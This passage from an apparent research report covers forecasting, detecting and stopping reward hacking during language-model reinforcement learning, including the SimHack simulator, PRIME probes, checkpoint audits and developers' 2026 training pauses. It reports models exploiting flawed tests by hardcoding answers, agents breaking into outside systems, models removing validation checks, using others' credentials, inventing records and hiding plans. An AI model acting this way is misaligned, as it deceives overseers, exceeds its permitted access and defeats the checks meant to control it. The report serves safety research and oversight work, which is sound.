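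Observing a few exploits would still leave the forecast imprecise. If the 2B model exploited the reward in 2 of its 1,000 rollouts and the 4B model in 15, the estimated slope would be about 2 and the forecast model size about 17B. The 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from roughly 0.6 to 3.5, so the forecast could be anywhere from 9B to 770B. That range also assumes that the logistic curve is right, and Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case.

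### Sudden abilities and coarse measurements

Researchers have argued about a similar problem in predicting ordinary abilities. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the small models' results. Some abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, seemed to appear abruptly at a certain size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. In their model, the error on each token shrinks smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, so the probability of getting one token right is

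p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. Suppose three models of increasing size get each token right with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On a five-token answer, their accuracy is 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks like a late surge. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, in equal steps.

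They checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. Small test sets had added to the illusion. With more test problems, even the smallest model was right more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

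A hack rate is also an all-or-nothing score, since a rollout counts only if the whole exploit works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an even simpler way for such a score to jump. If a model's skill rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, and a task counts as solved only above a skill threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the skill crosses that threshold.

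Other researchers found jumps that a finer score didn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The threshold was nearly the same for a Chinese exam set and two sets of maths problems.

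Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous scores on the exam questions: the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. The trend in both scores still changed at the threshold. The Brier score had already been improving before the threshold, though Du and colleagues note that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the jump still appeared with a continuous score on MMLU and on a set of commonsense questions.

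*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists more tasks with jumps under continuous scores, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for emergence. They divided the total change in a score by the typical change from one model size to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, below the cut-off for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

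Chance can also create a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with different random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. Even under a continuous score, the results fell into separate clusters. If the same happens with exploits, a larger model might be only somewhat more likely to learn one, yet a developer who trained one model of each size could see no exploitation at 2B and heavy exploitation at 4B.

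*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence suggests that only some jumps disappear with a better scoring method. A developer can't assume that a smooth measure of exploitation exists, but it is worth looking for one.

### What a finer measure of exploitation would need

A finer measure would have to detect changes in models that never complete an exploit. Suppose an exploit takes five independent steps. A 1B model succeeds at each step 5% of the time, and the odds of success double with each doubling of model size, so a 4B model succeeds at each step about 17% of the time. The 4B model then completes all five steps in about 1 in 6,300 attempts, so 1,000 rollouts would probably include no completed exploits.

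A developer who recorded the individual steps would see the odds of success doubling. Completing the exploit half the time requires an 87% success rate at each step, which this trend reaches after five more doublings, at about 130B parameters. The developer could make this forecast without having seen the whole exploit. But it works only if the developer knows which steps to record, the models attempt them, the steps are independent, and the trend continues.

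The measure would also have to reflect what competes with the exploit. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) use multiple-choice questions to show why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science benchmark, the log-probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated strongly with training compute on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the available answers, the share of questions with a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Switching to accuracy lowered that share further, and the Brier score didn't restore it. The correlations weakened because the probabilities of the wrong answers also changed as the models grew, in ways that were hard to predict.

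Exploits compete with honest solutions in the same way. If a larger model is twice as likely as a smaller one to write an exploit, and also twice as likely to write a correct program, the ratio between the two stays the same. So a smooth trend in the probability of the exploit alone would not be enough to predict which behaviour training will favour.

The score that Beigi and colleagues used to detect a build-up before hacking is the closest thing to a measure of partial exploitation. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete tests. For each program, they asked the checkpoint whether it solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how to pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The score is the share of programs on which all three answers got at least 4.

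Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts but had high scores averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had low scores averaged only 25%. Within a single run, the score therefore helped predict near-term hacking beyond what the current hack rate could predict.

It was less useful across model sizes. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models at the end of training:

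| Model size | Score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7B | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |

A smooth curve fits these results about as well as the threshold-like pattern Beigi and colleagues describe. The log-odds of hacking rose by about 1.1 per doubling of model size between 1.5B and 7B and by 0.7 between 7B and 14B. In either case, the score was low in the same model that rarely hacked, so it gave no earlier warning than the hack rate did.

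The link between the score and the hack rate also varied. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 0.48. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking 14B model to a reward based on the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03 while its score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed reward, the model was hacking again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score is therefore a reason for concern even when the hack rate is low, but it can't simply be converted into a hack rate. Measuring the score also requires examples of the exploits to show the model.

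### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models on examples of a task. They found that the ability to do the task then appeared in weaker models than it did with ordinary prompting, and that using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

They describe performance on a task as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is performance at chance level, A is how fast performance improves, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They then assume that this point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

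E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They call this an emergence law. Developers can fit it to small models and then extend it to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that E(D) is 1.8 + 0.05 × ln D. A model would need a loss below about 2.25 to show the ability after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, and below about 2.15 after 1,000. A model with a loss of 2.2 would therefore show it after 8,000 examples but not after 1,000. With only the five examples in a typical prompt, the loss would have to be below about 1.88. Developers can usually predict how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, so they could estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability from a prompt alone.

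Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3B model and checked it against 7B and 13B models. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. They then removed the strongest 3B checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could have made it with models that used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for maths word problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for commonsense questions. On the maths problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the factor of 3.9 is a little uncertain.

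Four times the compute is a small increase for a pilot's forecast to cover. It is enough to train a model four times as large if the amount of training data stays the same, but only twice as large if the data grows in proportion to the model. In the opening example, going from 4B to 30B takes at least 7.5 times the compute. Forecasts can cover much larger increases once a model has some of the ability. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's prediction of such a result across a factor of 1,000 in compute.

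Snell and colleagues also made one forecast for a harder task, writing programs for the APPS benchmark. The three Llama 2 models they used, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning the models, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to test the prediction.

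A developer could try the same with an exploit by seeding small models with different numbers of examples and extrapolating to zero examples. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that this would be difficult. Their small Llama model hacked more after fine-tuning on the set with fewer cheating solutions, whereas a formula based only on the number of cheating solutions would have predicted the opposite.

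Fine-tuning changes both a model's ability to use an exploit and its tendency to do so. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. If the fine-tuning examples mainly increase a small model's tendency to cheat, its results may be a poor guide to when a larger model would begin cheating without such examples.

### Forecasting rare failures of a fixed model

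For a model that no longer changes, developers can forecast failures on more prompts than they have tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad output for each prompt, even when no bad output has occurred. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts. If p is the highest probability expected among n prompts, their method assumes that

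−ln(−ln p)

rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a bad output with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a bad output about 1.7% of the time.

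Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts.

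This method could improve on the rule of three where exploits depend on the prompt, because it uses the probability of an exploit on each prompt, even where the test produced none. But Jones and colleagues assume that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same source. They also assume that the model stays the same, whereas a full training run changes the policy at every step. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a specific text, which a developer can do only for an exploit that someone has already written down.

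### SimHack: simulating how an exploit spreads

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that does account for changes in the policy during training. It is meant to predict the onset of hacking in a training run without doing the run. They define onset as the point at which half of all rollouts involve hacking. SimHack learns from smaller runs how hacking spreads, then applies this to a larger model whose starting behaviour the developer has measured.

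Most of Deng and colleagues' experiments used 992 programming problems in which the model could write its own run_tests() function, the same kind of loophole as in Wong and colleagues' environment. In a smaller set of experiments, the prompt showed some of the tests, and the model could write their answers directly into its program. Because Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes, they could label every rollout as correct, hacking or other.

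SimHack doesn't simulate the network's weights. For each prompt, it keeps only the probabilities of the three behaviours. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects the prompts that the planned run would use at that step.
2. It draws the planned number of rollouts for each prompt from the current probabilities.
3. It calculates each rollout's advantage, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those not selected at that step.

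The update works on log-odds relative to the "other" behaviour. Let Δ be the change in these log-odds since training began, for one behaviour on one prompt. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

new Δ = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

where η depends on the learning rate. A and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. A strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun, while b can start a new one. Each prompt has learned vectors that determine how strongly its rollouts affect other prompts and how strongly it responds to theirs. This allows a successful hack on one problem to make hacking more likely on another.

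Suppose a prompt starts with 10% correct rollouts, 1% hacks and 89% other, and that ηA is 0.05 and ηb is 0.1 for hacking. Δ starts at 0, and one update adds 0.1 to it. When Δ has reached 3, the hack rate is about 17% and the same batch adds 0.25. Hacking can therefore increase faster once it has become more common. The real values of A and b change with every batch and can be negative.

The 325 recorded runs used Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, Deng and colleagues took ten runs of the 0.6B model with the same learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts. They fitted SimHack to these runs by choosing the values that made the recorded behaviour most probable. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4B model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs of each recipe.

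The table gives SimHack's error in predicting each recipe's median onset. The last column is the benchmark mentioned earlier, in which five real runs predict the median of the other five:

| Recipe for the 4B model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hackable prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
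| Most hackable prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by median onset more accurately than five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. A simulation can be more accurate here because five runs give a noisy estimate of the median, while 100 simulated runs average out much of that noise.

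When a run never reached onset, Deng and colleagues recorded its last step instead. The zero error for both methods with the lower learning rate therefore probably means that hacking never became dominant, in the simulation or in reality. SimHack was right about that, but this is easier to predict than the exact step of onset. Without this recipe, SimHack is still clearly more accurate, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

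SimHack's lead was much smaller for runs that start hacking early. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset, penalizing late predictions more than early ones. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes. A developer who plans a single full run may care more about this early group than about the median.

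### What brings the onset forward

The initial hack rate did not determine onset in the recorded runs. This qualifies Prime Intellect's result with planted words. A higher starting rate usually meant an earlier onset in those experiments, but the model, the task and most of the training settings stayed the same.

Like using larger groups of rollouts, training on easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier, compared with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order puts the hard problems late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with an exploit. If so, a pilot that uses only the easy first part of the full run's problems would end before the riskiest part.

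Deng and colleagues used the SimHack simulator to choose four prompt orders from a set they designed to delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the share of correct solutions before onset was slightly higher. Across all eight orders, the forecast and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. They don't report real runs of the designs they rejected, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from selecting orders with SimHack and how much from the designs themselves.

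SimHack can also estimate which prompts do most to spread hacking. In the experiments with visible tests, many rollouts passed those tests with ordinary incorrect programs and few hardcoded the answers, but hardcoding eventually took over. The three prompts that SimHack ranked as most influential all had rollouts with hardcoded answers. A developer who looked only for the most common failure in a pilot would have focused on the ordinary incorrect programs.

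### Limits of the simulated forecast

SimHack uses the larger model but doesn't train it. Deng and colleagues measured starting behaviour with 1,024 rollouts for each of the 992 prompts, or about a million rollouts, while their training runs averaged about 59,000 each. Generating text takes less compute than training on it, and the same rollouts can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model. But the paper doesn't report the compute used to measure starting behaviour, so the total saving is unclear.

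Even a thousand rollouts per prompt may contain no exploit. The simulator can't take the logarithm of zero, so it replaces zero rates with a small positive number. If none of the starting rollouts contains an exploit, the forecast therefore depends partly on a number nobody has measured, as it did with the four clean models at the beginning. Choosing one in a million instead of one in 10,000 lowers the starting log-odds by 4.6, which could delay the predicted onset considerably.

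The tests also covered a narrow range. Both models came from the Qwen3 family, and the larger was about seven times the size of the smaller. The 4B model's runs averaged about 190 steps, far fewer than the longest published runs. The small and large runs used the same prompts, which SimHack requires because it learns separate vectors for each prompt and would have none for a new one. A full run that adds tasks, tools or longer episodes would need new small runs that include them.

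SimHack's accuracy may not carry over to exploits that only a larger model has the skill to use, which are the cases where a small pilot is most misleading. The 0.6B model could learn to write its own run_tests(), so its runs contained examples of that exploit spreading. When the small model lacks the skill for an exploit, its runs contain no such examples, and SimHack has no data on how the exploit spreads.

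SimHack also relies on labels, so it can predict when a known exploit will spread but not whether an unknown one exists. Deng and colleagues had complete tests and a list of the ways a program could cheat. A developer without these would probably count an undetected exploit as a correct solution, and SimHack would then forecast rising success.

A stress test could find some of the exploits missing from the forecast. The developer would use a strong attacker to search the environment, write a detector for each exploit found, then use small runs to estimate which would spread first. No published test of SimHack has included this, and the forecast would still omit any exploit that the attacker also missed.

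## Developers' practice: what is checked before and during a large training run

Forecasts and stress tests can miss an exploit that nobody has thought of, so developers have to decide how much evidence is enough to start a full run. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence that the model acts as intended and accepts human oversight (alignment).

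OpenAI counts smaller pilot runs as evidence, but it hasn't made clear how much weight it gives them. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The post doesn't report how large the smaller runs were, what they showed or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training is harder to make because the policy changes during the run.

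Under OpenAI's guidelines, AI agents and people check the training data, and the agents also repair flawed environments. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member then writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and estimating the risk separately. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The outline in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists worst-case stress tests and an analysis of prior runs. Those prior runs could be small pilots or the training of earlier models.

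An earlier model can also be a poor guide to a later one. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. According to thezvi, within a month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes the tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards, the safety reports that accompany those models. The tests check, for example, whether agents get around restrictions or hide obstacles from users, and the results apply to the models tested. The document doesn't mention pilot runs. OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

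Anthropic's experience supports that warning. Anthropic attributes its models' unauthorized access to real computer systems partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but its audits had not shown how severe the resulting behaviour could be.

### Scaling in stages

A developer can enlarge the run in stages and check the policy before each stage, instead of trying to certify a reward in advance. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's first set of risk rules, describes a schedule under which OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. These tests didn't target reward hacking, but a developer could check for it on the same schedule.

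If each stage continues training the same model with the same tools and fine-tuning data, the developer doesn't need to assume that a small model's exploit rate carries over to a large one. But the developer is still using each stage to predict the next. Growing a run from 4,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, the range Khatri and colleagues covered, takes between four and five doublings. The last doubling uses half the total compute, so a clean result at 50,000 GPU-hours leaves half the run untested.

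*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would put at least two tests within a fivefold increase. But an exploit can spread much faster. In Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver", one spread within about 20 steps. A 7,400-step run with a check at every doubling would have no check between step 3,700 and the end.

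OpenAI now also stages access to its models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Access widens at each stage, but the model doesn't necessarily get more training. Even so, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access.

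It is also difficult to decide where to place the stages. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, including greater skill at exploiting its reward.

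### Auditing checkpoints

A developer can also save the policy at regular intervals and score each checkpoint with a close proxy for the true reward. Training must not use this measure, or the policy may learn to exploit it too. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, scoring with the complete tests revealed a decline that the flawed tests did not show. Checkpoint audits can catch an exploit that appears after a short pilot would have ended.

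The work an audit takes depends mostly on how the developer measures true reward. If the true pass rate is about 50% and the developer samples 800 rollouts per checkpoint, a drop of five percentage points is about two standard errors. Auditing a 7,400-step run every 100 steps would then take about 59,000 rollouts, or 1% of what the run itself produces at 768 per step. Automated tests could easily score that many, but people who needed ten minutes per rollout would spend nearly 10,000 hours.

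Even so, a sharp transition can fall between two checkpoints. If it takes 20 steps and could begin at any time, an audit every 100 steps has only a one-in-five chance of catching it in progress. Otherwise, the policy will have already switched to the exploit by the next audit. OpenAI's guidelines include the ability to return to the last clean checkpoint, but the policy may learn the same exploit again unless someone fixes the reward.

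Developers often have no good measure of true reward. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to rely on proxies for alignment because it can't put a model in every possible situation. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being evaluated unexpectedly respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. If the same holds for checkpoints of one model, developers may be able to tell from an audit that a policy is getting worse even when they can't measure its hack rate accurately.

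Developers read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of cheating. If graders reward or punish that reasoning during training, the policy may learn to hide its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on keeping the reasoning away from graders, which is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI accidentally gave some graders access to the reasoning, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, so OpenAI's mistake may have done little damage.

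The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs as attackers, to look for weaknesses in sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure. This helps because the attacker in a stress test before training may be weaker than the policy will be by the end of the run. A checkpoint's skills match the policy's, at least until training resumes.

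Outside auditors are beginning to examine checkpoints too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations in November 2026. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read its rollouts and monitoring records. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions.

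These audits may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but a four-month study is slow when a company can plan a new release within weeks of the last. thezvi and three former OpenAI safety researchers also object that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### Reviewing high-reward rollouts

Audits that compare average scores can miss a rare exploit, so developers also need to read individual rollouts. Rollouts with high rewards are a good place to start because training will reinforce them, but with a pass-or-fail test this may not narrow the search much. If half of all rollouts pass and 1% of all rollouts are exploits that pass, only 2% of the passing rollouts are exploits.

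Under GRPO, advantage is a better guide than reward for choosing which rollouts to read, because the next update will most strongly reinforce a rollout that is the only one in its group to pass. Reading such rollouts first directs attention to hard problems and can reveal an unanticipated exploit that a detector for known exploits might miss.

Reviewers can still mistake a clever exploit for a solution, especially when the model's reasoning hides the shortcut. They also can't see what the model would do under slightly different conditions. To find out, OpenAI uses auditor agents that change a task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, using other people's credentials and replacing lost records with invented ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often ordinary rollout review missed the same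 behaviour.

### Probing for hacking before it appears

Rollout reviews and checkpoint audits detect an exploit only once the policy has begun to use it. Beigi and colleagues tried to measure an ability that the policy learns earlier, using the three probe questions described in the section on forecasts. A policy with this ability can recognize a program that the flawed tests would wrongly accept and knows how to exploit that. They call the ability PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation.

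Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs of PRIME in the model's reasoning and internal activity. They found directions in that activity (patterns across many of the network's internal values) that corresponded to the concepts involved. Removing these directions reduced hacking, which suggests that PRIME helps cause it. Checkpoints with more PRIME on coding tasks also showed more misalignment on other tasks.

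The probe score rose about 40 steps before the hack rate, so a developer who ran the probes every 100 steps would have only about a 40% chance of testing a checkpoint in that window. The probes would therefore have to run more often than a typical audit. The researchers found this lead time in coding environments with exploitable tests written for pytest, a Python testing tool. It could differ with a learned reward model or on tasks that take hundreds of actions.

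In PRIME, the probe score stayed high even after a corrected reward had almost stopped the hacking. A developer who rolls back to the last checkpoint without visible hacking may therefore resume from a policy that is already good at exploiting the tests. Rolling back to a checkpoint with a low probe score would be safer but would discard more training.

### Stopping rules and the pauses of 2026

None of these checks specifies how bad a result has to be before training stops. If developers decide this after seeing the result, they can talk themselves into continuing an expensive run, so it helps to set the threshold beforehand.

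A good threshold is hard to set because frequent checks produce false alarms. If a developer audits 74 checkpoints and each audit independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 98%. Lowering that to 5% requires cutting each audit's chance to about 0.07%. With 800 rollouts per checkpoint, training would then stop only after a measured drop of about eight percentage points in the true pass rate, compared with four if each audit's chance stayed at 5%.

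At OpenAI, one stopping rule worked largely as intended. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model with Critical capability, meaning it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It tightened security without waiting for proof, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. Further tests then confirmed that Astra had passed the threshold. But the rule concerned hacking into computers, and a model could exploit its reward in many other ways without coming near that threshold.

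OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. AI reviewers, which use more compute, then examine anything suspicious. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

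In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It also replayed the records of the July attack through the new monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors needed to catch.

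Anthropic stopped individual environments as well as individual attempts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By the end of the month it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in high-risk reinforcement learning environments. According to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), the company added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Some environments stayed paused until someone could review them manually or update the classifier. Pausing one environment disrupts training much less than pausing a whole run, but the developer has to know which environments are flawed.

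The rules behind these pauses mostly concerned security breaches. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may never leave its sandbox or access anything forbidden, so it could exploit its reward for a whole run without triggering a pause. OpenAI tracks broader signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, but it does not say how frequent those signs would have to be for it to stop.

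thezvi argues that OpenAI's guidelines should also count an attempt as an incident when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. For reward hacking, this would mean recording failed attempts to fool the tests, which earn no reward and may be the first sign that a policy has begun to look for an exploit.
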